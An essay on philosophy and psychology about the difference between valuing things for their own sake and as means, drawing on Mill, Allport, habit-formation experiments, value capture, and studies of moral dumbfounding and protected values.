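Dorsey claims only that instrumental value is sometimes intrinsic, and the painkiller is a plausible case. His argument will not work for every useful thing. A key, for example, becomes useless when somebody changes the lock, although the key itself stays the same.

This doesn't show that the pen is valuable for its own sake. The painkiller is worth having only because pain relief is good, so its value is derivative even if that value depends entirely on the drug's chemistry. Whether a thing's value depends on its internal properties is therefore a different question from whether it depends on something else being good, and Tucker's argument about the pen depends on the second.

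### Korsgaard's later view

In 1983 Korsgaard argued, following Kant, that a good will has value in itself and that other ends get their value from it. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, by 1998 she had come to think that we also confer our own value, and she regretted having made value sound like a substance that passes from people to the things they choose.

Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, argues that everything good is good for someone, whether a person or another animal. On this view, goodness is a relation, not a property that a thing could have by itself. A carrot is good for a rabbit because it meets the rabbit's needs, but having a carrot isn't good for a cat. If friendship were simply good in itself, it should be good for a tortoise to have friends, yet tortoises are solitary animals, though she notes an exception in a footnote.

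She explains the goodness of tools in the same way. A good hammer must be heavy enough to drive in nails but light enough for a person to swing accurately, and it is no use to a fish. Its goodness therefore depends on the kind of creature that uses it.

If she is right, nothing belongs in the left-hand column of the table, because nothing is good apart from its relation to someone. But she still distinguishes ends from means. She calls an end "just-plain-good" when we decide it is worth pursuing, provided we can pursue it by acting rightly. Not everything that is good for someone passes this test. A steady aim is good for a would-be assassin, but that is no reason to help him acquire one.

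Tucker takes it to be uncontroversial that final value is impartial, so he concludes that examples like the coat show only that a thing has value for a particular person, which is not final value. Korsgaard now thinks that all value is value for someone, so that objection would not worry her. But the rest of Tucker's argument still applies. The coat is good for its wearer because warmth is good for her, and warmth is something other than the coat.

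Korsgaard's view also has difficulty with untouched wilderness, the example Tucker found hardest. If a forest is good because it is good for someone, the obvious candidates are the animals that live there, but a lifeless canyon on another planet has none. Anyone who thinks such a canyon would be worth preserving, even if no creature ever saw it or benefited from it, has a reason to reject her view.

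### If Tucker is right

Even if Tucker is right about final value, people can still value something for two separate reasons. The roofer likes being well, and that has nothing to do with needing a strong back for work. Her health can therefore be both good in itself and useful.

Parts and wholes are more complicated because value can pass between them in either direction. Tucker is willing to make an exception for wholes whose value comes from their parts. A happy life could then be valuable for its own sake because it contains friendship and music, which could also be valuable for their own sakes. But the exception does not cover a part whose value comes only from the whole. If honesty is worth having only because a happy life requires it, its value is derivative. Mill's view is consistent with this, because he thinks virtue and the other ingredients of happiness are desirable in themselves.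 The golfer who puts up with putting for the sake of the game does not value putting for itself.

If Tucker is right, the coat, the pen and Diana's dress have no final value, but people may still value them for themselves. Tucker objects that his opponents infer what is valuable from what people value, and he points out that one person may love what another hates. This is a fair criticism of an argument about final value, but it gives us no reason to doubt that the dress's admirer values it for itself.

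It can still be hard to say what she loves. She might value the dress for Diana's sake, as Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. Suppose a jeweller secretly swaps Rudolph's ring for an identical one. The new ring would remind him of his wife just as well, but if he found out, he would want the old one back. So he does not value his original ring merely as a reminder. It is harder to tell whether he values the ring itself or is being loyal to his marriage, and there may be no definite answer.

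In either case, his attachment to the ring depends on a fact about its past, as does the admirer's attachment to Diana's dress. She would not swap the dress for a more beautiful one, but she might quickly lose interest in it if she learned that Diana had never owned it.

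## How does a means come to be valued for itself, and is that ever reasonable?

Money is the usual example of something people first want as a means and later want for itself. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because it is valuable only for what it will buy. Yet some people come to care more about owning it than spending it. Their desire for money may even grow while their desire for what it buys fades.

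Mill explains by association how people come to value a means for itself. Money helps people get almost everything else they want, so they come to associate it with those satisfactions, until having it makes them happy and lacking it makes them unhappy. Mill thinks people come to love power and fame in much the same way, though both also give some immediate pleasure, and he gives a similar account of the love of virtue. He thinks life would be poor if we could never add to the few primitive desires we start with. The pleasures we acquire can last longer than the primitive ones and fill more of our lives.

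But a rich old man who goes on saving may not love money for itself. He may fear another crash, and so still want money as a means. Or he may save because he has always done so. Mill points out that people often continue from habit what they once did for a reason, sometimes against their own considered preference. So before we conclude that a means has become an end, we have to rule out both habit and a further purpose that we haven't noticed.

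### The sailor who became a banker

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that means often become ends. He thought that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree grows from a seed that has stopped feeding it. Many psychologists of his day instead traced every adult motive to a few instincts. William McDougall's theory, for example, traced a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac to the parental instinct.

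One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Another is a workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. A third is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted baby only because she fears the law and the neighbours' gossip. The child grows up to be a criminal and drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. Her case is especially striking because the fear of gossip that once made her care for him now gives her a reason to stop.

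If these histories are accurate, all three people have acquired a terminal value. However, Allport says only that the sailor "may" have begun by wanting wages, and other explanations are possible. Perhaps the sailor, now a banker, misses his shipmates and would be just as happy to meet them in a pub. The sea would then still be a means, but to their company instead of wages.

Allport's examples also include two different kinds of change. He describes a student who takes a course because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. She learned enough about the subject to love it, which gave her a new reason to study it. A miser's love of his coins is left over from his desire for what they could buy. He has lost that reason for valuing them, and there is nothing comparable for him to discover in the coins that could replace it.

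Allport supports his examples with experiments, many of them on rats. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often went on performing it when they were full. Others kept to a long, difficult path for a time after learning an easier one. Olson put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, he found no trace of irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal.

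Allport also counts phobias, nervous tics and an alcoholic's cravings as motives that have outlasted their causes. These are poor examples of new values. A man who has been terrified of trains since childhood doesn't value his terror, and he might pay a good deal to be rid of it. So a motive can outlast its original purpose without the person coming to value its object.

McDougall had already objected to theories of this kind. If practice turned means into ends, the skills we practise most should attract us most, yet people rarely get dressed for the sake of getting dressed. Allport conceded the point and revised the theory, claiming that a skill attracts us for its own sake only while we are still learning it. Toddlers walk for the sake of walking, and new drivers are eager to drive, but once they have mastered these skills they mostly use them to get somewhere. In Allport's view, science,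 art and love continue to attract people because nobody ever fully masters them.

This is plausible for the workman, who can always do a better job. It is less plausible for another of Allport's examples, a man in the city who longs for the hills where he grew up, because he isn't trying to complete anything. Still, the revision is important because, under the revised theory, repetition alone is not enough to turn a means into an end.

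### What a rat wants from a lever

Later psychologists developed a way to test whether an animal is still acting for the sake of a result. They teach a hungry rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they put the rat off that food, usually by making it ill after it eats some. They then return it to the lever and count how often it presses. They give it no food during this test so that it can't learn directly that pressing now brings something it dislikes.

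Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave rats two foods, only one of which the rats earned by pressing a lever. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the rest averse to the other food. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. This suggests that they had been pressing to get that food, and that pressing was worth less to them once they no longer wanted it.

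In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he put them off the food, but rats that had made 500 pressed just as much whether or not he had put them off it. The experiment gives us no reason to think that the second group had come to value pressing for itself. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) describes a habit as something an animal does automatically in response to its surroundings, without having the goal in mind. Nothing in Adams's results suggests that a rat would go out of its way to reach a lever, as the banker might cross a country to reach the sea.

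Long training does not always produce a habit. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever only while a tone was sounding. In experiments without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit, but these rats still pressed less after 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewarded presses when the experimenters made the food unappealing to them. About half of the tones in this design passed without any food. When the experimenters ensured that the rats earned at least one pellet during every tone, the rats did form a habit.

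Bouton proposes that habits form because animals stop attending to what they are doing once they can predict the reward. He also reports that a surprising reward or a change of surroundings can make a rat act for the sake of the result again. If he is right, habit is quite unlike the attachments that interested Allport, because a violinist who has come to love her instrument attends more closely to it.

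### Five attempts to give people habits

People sometimes act out of habit. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) repeat the story of a professor who heads for the usual door of his office building although he knows builders have closed it. When he notices his mistake, he walks to another door. He was thinking about something else and had no attachment to the first door.

Psychologists have found it much harder to train such habits in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported one success. Volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to show a similar effect, the last two closely repeating the 2009 procedure.

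| What people were working for | Number of people | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a computer task | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses in a day | about 8,600 presses in three days |
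| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses in a day | about 11,400 presses in three days |

In the first experiment, volunteers pressed a pedal with the left or right foot to prevent a shock to the wrist on that side. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shocks and told the volunteers they had done so. People largely stopped pressing the pedal for that wrist and went on pressing the other. The group with more training did not differ reliably from the group with less. In the coin task, the experimenters announced a stock market crash that made some of the coins lose people points instead of earning them. Again, people mostly responded only for the coins that still earned points, however long they had practised.

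None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less flexible. In the last three, the data were about four times as likely if the length of training made no difference as if it did. The evidence from the shock and noise experiments was closer to neutral. De Wit and colleagues warn that their training may have been too short, and mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. They also describe a field experiment in which people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. It would be odd to explain this by saying they had come to value stale popcorn for itself.

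Some people in these experiments do keep pressing for things they are supposed not to want. In two later attempts to repeat the 2009 result, other research teams found that most of their volunteers did this whether they had trained for one day or three, and suggested that one day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of the volunteers still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they may have hoped to eat it later. Others may have pressed because they were bored.

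To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth real money. After training, they told the volunteers that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Most of the 107 people analysed adjusted their pressing, and three days of training had no more effect than one. Those who went on pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and found more habit-like pressing among people who had not really been put off the snacks. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a similar doubt about earlier experiments, because the participants knew enough about the outcomes that they could have been acting to bring them about.

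These people were still pressing as a means to something, not from habit or because they had acquired a new terminal value. The experimenters had misjudged what they wanted.

However, people do show habits when they have to answer quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave the habitual response under time pressure but responded correctly when they had longer to prepare. A value should not disappear when a person has another second to think, as these habitual responses did. The professor, too, stops wanting to use the closed door as soon as he remembers that it is closed.

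### Value attached to acts

The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed a more promising mechanism in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013). He distinguishes two ways of choosing what to do. A person can work out what each act would lead to and compare the results, or she can rely on a value she has learned to attach to the act itself because similar acts have gone well or badly for her before. The second method is quicker, but it doesn't account for what is unusual about the present case.

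Cushman uses this distinction to explain moral judgments. Many people think it would be wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley even if that would save five others. On his account, this is partly because they have learned to recoil from pushing people. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues asked volunteers to act out violence they knew was harmless, such as hitting a false leg with a hammer. The volunteers' blood vessels constricted more when they did this than when they watched somebody else do it.

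Cushman's mechanism is close to Mill's idea of association, and it explains more clearly how the value gets attached. Unlike habit, it also explains why someone might object to an act whatever its results. But a volunteer who flinches at hitting a rubber leg may laugh about it afterwards and say she has nothing against doing it, in which case her flinch does not express a value. Someone else may feel the same reluctance about lying, think it over, and conclude that she would rather not be a liar even when a lie would do no harm. She then values honesty for itself, and Cushman's mechanism may be part of the reason.

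It is less clear that the same mechanism produces habits. de Wit and colleagues discuss studies that measured how far people rely on this second way of learning and then gave them a devaluation test. The measure did not predict who would keep responding for things that had lost their value.

### Points, ice cream and enjoyment

Christopher Hsee and colleagues, in *Medium Maximization* (2003), describe an experiment that resembles the love of money on a small scale. Volunteers could do a six-minute task for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or a seven-minute task for a gallon of pistachio. Most chose the shorter task. For another group, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100, but 60 points could buy only the vanilla and 100 only the pistachio. Many more people in this group chose the longer task, although people generally preferred vanilla.

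The points led participants to do extra work for ice cream they liked less, probably because they assumed that 100 points must be better than 60 and didn't think any further. This doesn't show that they wanted points for their own sake. Few of them would probably have accepted 100 points and no ice cream. Mill's miser, by contrast, wants money even though he knows he will never spend it.

In *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), Arie Kruglanski and colleagues argue that people come to enjoy an activity for itself when they associate it so closely with its goal that the two seem to fuse. Ayelet Fishbach and Kaitlin Woolley defend a similar view in *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation* (2022). If a woman goes for walks to relax and relaxes as soon as she sets off, she will hardly separate the walking from the relaxing. If she walks to lower her risk of heart disease in thirty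 years, she will think of the walking and its benefit as separate things.

On this account, a reward can, surprisingly, make an activity feel less like a means. Woolley and Fishbach found that people enjoyed a task more when its reward came sooner, and they argue that the short delay tied the reward more closely to the task. But rewards can also make an activity less appealing. In a well-known experiment from 1973, nursery-school children who liked drawing drew less in their free time after adults had promised them a certificate for it and given it to them. A defender of fusion can reply that a certificate has little to do with drawing, so it gave the children a separate goal. That is a reasonable reply, but the theory would be more convincing if we could always predict which rewards will fuse with an activity.

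Enjoying a task for its own sake is closer to a terminal value than anything in the lever and key-pressing experiments, but it is a small one. A volunteer who enjoys a laboratory task for ten minutes may never think of it again, while the mother in Allport's example stood by her son for decades. We can only guess how the lasting attachments in Allport's stories began. Experimenters know exactly how their volunteers' motives began, but they rarely produce an attachment that lasts. So many people can give examples from their own lives that we have good reason to believe means often become ends, but we have much weaker evidence about how this happens.

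### When the number takes over

Suppose a woman buys a step counter because she wants to be healthier. A year later, she paces around her kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps, although her knee hurts and she badly needs sleep.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of change "value capture" in a 2024 article of that name. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she comes to rely mainly on that version when deciding what to do. Students may begin by wanting to understand a subject and end up pursuing grades, and researchers may end up pursuing citation counts.

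Part of the trouble is that the number leaves things out, as the step count leaves out the state of the woman's knee. But Nguyen also objects to where the number comes from. Institutions need measures that work for thousands of people at once, so they cannot tailor them to what matters in one person's life. Someone who adopts such a measure as her own goal has let people who did not have her in mind decide what she cares about. In his book *The Score* (2026), he contrasts these measures with the scores in games, which can be a delight. We can take up a game's goal for an evening and drop it when the game is over, but to stop caring about a grade average is much harder.

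The woman with the step counter may not value steps for themselves. She may still believe they are good for her, and stop pacing when a friend points out that she is limping. Then she was mistaken about means, and capture only kept her from noticing the mistake. If she agrees with her friend and still wants the steps, she is more like the miser.

Simple measures can also do good. A man who has never managed to exercise for his health might run for years to avoid breaking a streak on his phone. If he also comes to enjoy running, he will have found something worth caring about through the streak, just as Allport's student did through the timetable.

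### Why it can help to want things for themselves

Some benefits come only to people who are not aiming at them. A man who goes to a party purely to enjoy himself, and keeps checking whether he is, will probably have a worse time than the guests who are interested in the conversation. Sidgwick observed that people who think too much about their own pleasure tend to get less of it, and called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Mill says in his *Autobiography* that only people who aim at something other than their own happiness are happy.

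If this is right, even a person who cared only about pleasure would have a reason to start caring about other things for their own sake. But this is a claim about how human minds work, and it does not hold for every pleasure. Someone who takes an aspirin only to stop a headache gets as much relief as anyone else. The claim is most convincing for friendship and absorbing work, where much of the pleasure comes from caring about something other than oneself.

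Peter Railton applies the same idea to morality in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). In his example, Juan and Linda are married but live in different cities. Linda has been feeling low, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, though he could have given the fare to a charity that would use it to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. When a friend asks him to justify this, Juan says that the world is better when people can have a relationship like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who needed help most.

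Juan visited Linda because he loves her and she was unhappy, not to improve the world. But he also believes that this kind of love generally does good, and if he became convinced that it did great harm, he would try to change. Railton thinks that someone whose only moral standard is the good of everyone can consistently live like this, and even accepts that giving the money to the charity might have been the right act this time. Juan may still have the best character for him to have, because a man who could easily have stayed at home would not love his wife as Juan does, and might do less good over a lifetime.

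Juan would change if he learned that his love did harm, but it doesn't follow, as a critic may object, that he values it only as a means to doing good. A man who loves running would give it up if his doctor told him it was damaging his heart, but he doesn't run for the sake of his heart. Good health is a condition on his running, not its purpose. In the same way, Juan's belief that his love does good allows him to act on it, but doing good isn't his purpose in acting.

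### Choosing something to care about

Harry Frankfurt gives a more general reason for having terminal values, which he calls "final ends", in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). Means are useful because they serve our ends, but Frankfurt points out that ends are useful too, because without them we would have nothing worthwhile to do. A woman who restores an old boat gains months of absorbing work as well as a boat, and she would have had no reason to do the work if she had not wanted the boat. Having that goal is therefore also a means to a life full of activity that matters to her.

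So when we choose an end, we should consider the activities it would lead to as well as how good it would be to achieve it. A modest goal that takes years of interesting work may give someone a better life than a grander one they could achieve by signing a cheque. But the activities cannot be the only test, since hoarding money also keeps a miser busy.

A person can choose a terminal value for an instrumental reason. David Schmidtz explains how in *Choosing Ends* (1994) by distinguishing our reasons for adopting an end from our reasons for pursuing it. Suppose a newly retired man takes up gardening because his days are empty and he needs something to care about. Three years later, he is out in the rain protecting his seedlings from slugs because he wants them to live, rather than because he needs something to care about. Schmidtz calls the man's original goal of having something to care about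 a "maieutic" end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because he achieved it by coming to have another end.

People cannot simply decide to love something. The man could decide to spend his mornings in the garden, but he might have found gardening dull. Allport mentions a professional hostess who has to smile at guests. She finds the role irksome at first, grows fond of it, and is unhappy when she loses it. Mill likewise thinks that we can strengthen a person's weak desire for virtue only by getting him to associate doing right with pleasure, or doing wrong with pain.

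However, the benefits of valuing something do not show that it is worth valuing. Suppose an uncle promises his niece a fortune if she comes to love a particular paper clip for its own sake. She has an excellent reason to try, perhaps by hypnosis, but succeeding would not make the paper clip any more worthy of love. The arguments from Railton, Frankfurt and Schmidtz show that it can be sensible to acquire a terminal value, but they do not show that the thing valued has any final value.

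This hardly matters in the best cases. Linda is worth loving whether or not Juan's love makes the world better, and the gardener's plants are beautiful. Money is harder to defend because it has little value apart from its uses. The strongest defence of the miser would be that saving gives him pleasure and harms nobody. Mill would accept this defence, since he tolerates acquired desires such as the love of money until they do more harm than good to the general happiness. But he adds that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person a danger to others.

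Mill wants people to do right from a settled habit that no longer depends on pleasure or pain. He thinks this habit is good only as a means, because it lets other people rely on us even when our feelings change. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because honesty is good for business, her customers can trust her only as long as cheating would cost her more than it earned. A shopkeeper who would be ashamed to cheat a child is safer to deal with. She may do better business as a result, but only if she stays honest even when it costs her money.

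An attachment that holds firm in this way can also be hard to correct. Allport describes the kind of businessman who has long been financially secure but still drives himself to carry out his plans, until he ruins his health and sometimes ends up poor again. His work once protected him from poverty, and if he still cared about that protection as he used to, he would have noticed when his work stopped providing it. Juan is better placed because he would notice if his marriage to Linda were doing serious harm, even though he doesn't weigh up each visit to her.

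## How can one tell which values are terminal, and how many are mixed?

The sailor who became a banker may not know whether he wants the sea itself or only his old shipmates. To tell whether something is valued for its own sake, philosophers imagine it existing alone or without its usual effects, while decision analysts keep asking why it matters. Privacy is a good test case because it is so useful that we may wonder whether anyone also wants it for itself.

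Suppose Nadia keeps a diary and doesn't want anyone to read it. A reader might laugh at her or repeat what she has written about her boss. She also writes more honestly when she knows that nobody will read it. Would she still mind someone reading it if that had none of these effects?

### Imagining privacy on its own

Moore's isolation test, in which we imagine a thing existing alone, is hard to apply to privacy, because a person has privacy only in relation to other people who might find out about her. If Nadia were alone in the universe, nobody could read her diary, but it would be odd to say she had privacy. If we add other people, we also add their curiosity and gossip, which bring back the effects the test was meant to exclude.

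Moore also compares whole worlds, which works better here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks us to imagine one world that contains only pleasure, and another that has slightly less pleasure but also has knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. He thinks it absurd to call the first world better. We can test privacy the same way by imagining two worlds where people do the same things and are equally happy, but in one of them someone secretly watches everyone and never acts on what he sees. Anyone who prefers the world without the watcher seems to value privacy for its own sake.

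The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm later changed the test so that we don't have to imagine anything existing alone. In his 1981 version, we think about a state of affairs without reference to its circumstances or consequences, and ask what attitude towards it would be fitting. We can do this with privacy, although it may be hard to tell whether we have stopped thinking about its consequences.

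Moore and Chisholm asked what is good, which is a different question from what Nadia values. She might decide that the secretly watched world is just as good as the other and still hate the thought of living in it. So to learn about her terminal values, we have to ask which world she would want.

### Removing the effects

A simpler test is to ask whether Nadia would still want privacy if it had none of its usual effects. Suppose her flatmate reads her diary, puts it back where he found it and forgets it all by evening. She never finds out, and nobody treats her any differently. If she would still rather he hadn't read it, she seems to value privacy for more than its effects.

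However, she may object because her flatmate is a friend who betrayed her trust. We can check by imagining that a removal man opened the diary by mistake and read a page instead. If she wouldn't mind that, she may care more about loyalty than about privacy.

The test can also fail when a person has two reasons and either would be enough. Nadia's neighbour Tom keeps his curtains closed because burglars might see his computer and because the people opposite might gossip about his messy flat. He would still close them if only one of these reasons disappeared, so someone who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither matters to him and that he values privacy for itself. But if both reasons disappeared together, he might happily leave the curtains open.

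A useful effect can also hide a terminal value. Tom might dislike being seen even by a harmless stranger. But as long as there are burglars about, he would close the curtains either way, so we can't tell from his behavior.

### Asking why it matters

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, helps people and organisations work out what they want before they compare their options. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he complains that most people do these in the reverse order. Analysts who use his approach separate "means objectives" from "fundamental objectives" by repeatedly asking, "Why is that important?"

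The Journal of Petroleum Technology applies the distinction to a pipeline. The operator wants fewer accidents because accidents can kill people and damage the environment. Fewer accidents also reduce repair costs and keep the pipeline running, which brings in revenue. The operator should score its options on deaths, environmental damage, costs and revenue, but not on accidents as well, because that would count the same harm twice.

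But costs and revenue are fundamental objectives in this example, even though hardly anyone wants a low repair bill for its own sake. Keeney's approach identifies the objectives that matter for a particular decision. *Value-Focused Thinking*, a summary of his 1992 book, says that an ends objective in one frame is a means objective in another. To find a terminal value, we have to keep asking why an objective matters after the pipeline operator would reasonably have stopped.

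The question also tends to miss mixed values. If someone asks Nadia why nobody should read her diary, she may say that privacy helps her write honestly. If they ask why that matters, she may say that writing honestly helps her understand her own feelings. Both answers are true, but the conversation has moved on from privacy before anyone has found out whether she also wants it for its own sake. At each step, the questioner should also ask whether Nadia would still want the thing if it did not help in that way.

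She might instead say that privacy is part of running her own life. Privacy would then be part of something larger, as putting is part of a round of golf, rather than a means to it. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists two further questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly that help with such answers: what the person means by an objective, and what more general objective it is an aspect of.

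People also forget many of the things they want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, report that people left to themselves often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later recognise as important, even when the decision has serious consequences for them. So if Nadia never mentions wanting privacy for itself, she may still want it.

### When a means feels like an end

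All three tests rely on how people feel about unusual cases, and those feelings come from ordinary life. If Nadia has been embarrassed whenever someone read her private writing, she may dread the removal man's mistake even when we tell her it will do no harm. She could easily take this dread for a terminal value.

Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, warns that people may mistakenly think they want something for itself when it reliably goes together with something else they want. He recommends thought experiments that separate the two. For example, to find out whether somebody values biodiversity for itself, we can ask them about a rare rodent species that affects nothing else.

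If she would be sorry to lose the rodent, she may value biodiversity for itself, or she may be reacting as she has learned to react to extinctions that do matter. If she wouldn't be sorry, that is better evidence that she values biodiversity for what it does. It isn't conclusive, though, since one obscure rodent may be too small a part of biodiversity for her to notice any regret.

It may help to tell people where their feelings could have come from and ask again. If Nadia accepts that old embarrassments may explain her dread but, on reflection, still doesn't want strangers to read her diary, we have more reason to call privacy one of her terminal values.

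### Supporters and opponents of the death penalty

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 people in Northern California, of whom 58.8% supported the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Respondents generally said their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong. They also knew little about the relevant facts.

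Deterrence may still be one of their reasons. A supporter may believe both that executions prevent murders and that murderers deserve to die, and think either reason sufficient. Like Tom with his curtains, she would not change her mind if she lost one of these reasons, even though she does care about preventing murders.

The answer also would not prove that a supporter values executions for more than their effects. She may think that executing a murderer stops him from killing again, which is a different effect from frightening other people. An opponent who would still object if executions deterred murder may think killing prisoners is wrong in itself, or may worry that courts will execute innocent people. Ellsworth and Ross found that opponents cared more than supporters about guarantees of a fair legal process, which fits both explanations.

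Ellsworth and Ross themselves are more sceptical. Respondents tended to endorse every reason that favoured their own side. Ellsworth and Ross take this as a sign that people do not derive their attitude from a set of reasons, and suggest that it may be an emotional expression of how they see themselves politically. This is plausible, but someone who thinks there are several good arguments for her view would also endorse several reasons.

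People were also predicting how they would react to evidence, which is not the same as reacting to it. In a later review, *Hardening of the Attitudes*, Gross and Ellsworth (1994) recommend comparing the death penalty with specific alternatives, which would be a useful addition to the question about deterrence. A supporter who would be just as content with life imprisonment, if it protected the public equally well, probably favours executions mainly as protection.

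### Julie and Mark

Psychologists have also tried to take away people's reasons one by one. The best-known attempt, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), uses a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. The researchers meant the story to involve no harm, and an interviewer reminded participants of this when they mentioned harm.

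At first, only 20% of participants said that what the siblings did was all right, and this rose to 32% by the end. Many of the others ran out of reasons but still thought it wrong. Jonathan Haidt calls this "moral dumbfounding" and thinks it shows that such judgments come from a flash of revulsion, with reasons added later. The study included only 31 students, all at one American university.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that people never believed the story was harmless. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students gave an average of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only about 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

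In the second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students, and 21 disapproved of what the siblings did. Nineteen of the 21 then heard the interviewer argue that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement saying they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looked like dumbfounding. Yet at the end, all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences.

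When the researchers pointed out that seventeen students' answers seemed inconsistent, all seventeen agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons about harm. Most explained that they had felt pressured, or thought they were supposed to answer as if nothing bad would happen. They had gone along with the interviewer's story without believing it.

Some of their reasons would still have applied even if they had believed it. Twelve of the 21 said that the siblings *could* have harmed themselves emotionally. We can condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he took a risk. Similarly, Nadia may object to her flatmate reading her diary because he might have repeated something, even though he didn't. To remove this reason, we have to imagine that there was never any risk of harm.

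For their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who really had no reason of this kind to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms somebody. Four of the 14 had still said that what the siblings did was not all right. In interviews, one changed her mind about the siblings and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. A third said he had only been reporting what most people think. The fourth kept both his principle and his disapproval, and couldn't reconcile them.

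The researchers count this as one dumbfounded student in 53. A defender of Haidt could fairly reply that it should be one in the 14, because the other 39 had reasons and so could not have been dumbfounded. He could add that the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, which may have pushed two students to change their answers to remove it. Even one in 14 is far below the 68% in the original study who still would not say the act was all right. On this evidence, most people who condemn Julie and Mark have a reason.

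It is harder to tell whether their condemnation depends on their reasons. Students who expected the siblings' relationship to suffer were much more likely to disapprove, and this expectation predicted disapproval better than disgust did. But the students judged the siblings four weeks before the researchers asked them about harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm because they already think an act is wrong. Such people would sincerely believe in the harm, but would disapprove even without that belief.

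A person who can give no further reason for a value need not be confused. If she wants siblings not to sleep together, whatever the consequences, she can no more explain why than Hume's man can explain why he hates pain. Royzman and colleagues found that students who had said things like "incest is fundamentally wrong" were more likely to choose the view that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. Some of the answers Haidt took for dumbfounding may therefore be ordinary statements of a terminal value.

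A different story about a harmless act fits this better. Royzman and colleagues asked 26 students about a woman who cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. Only 27% thought this morally wrong, and those who did mentioned what the flag stands for and the respect it deserves. They did not need to imagine any harm to object, and neither does Rudolph when he refuses a perfect copy of his wedding ring.

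### Values that people call absolute

Many people say that no economic benefit could justify cutting down an ancient forest. Psychologists call a value "protected" when someone refuses to trade it for anything else. *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that these values express absolute rules about what to do, rather than concerns about the consequences.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes people who say that they themselves should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. These people object to taking part even when it makes no difference, so they seem to care about more than saving trees.

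A value can be absolute without being terminal. A nurse may refuse ever to reuse a needle only because of the risk of infection. A terminal value also doesn't have to be absolute. A man who loves music for itself may skip a concert to sit with a sick friend. So someone who gives up an absolute claim may still value the thing for itself.

Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold such claims. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students and asked whether each was unacceptable however great the benefits. On average, students said yes to 57% of them. Ninety percent ruled out a company dumping its rubbish in a river, but only 28% ruled out eating tuna when the boats kill many dolphins. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that might justify each thing they had ruled out. They could do this for about half of these answers, but changed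 only about 10% of them.

A third experiment, online, gave people more ways to qualify their answers. Among the 44 people whom the researchers challenged, the proportion of absolute answers fell from 57% to 54%, which could easily be chance. People gave up the absolute answer 40% of the time when they could think of a counterexample, compared with 5% when they could not.

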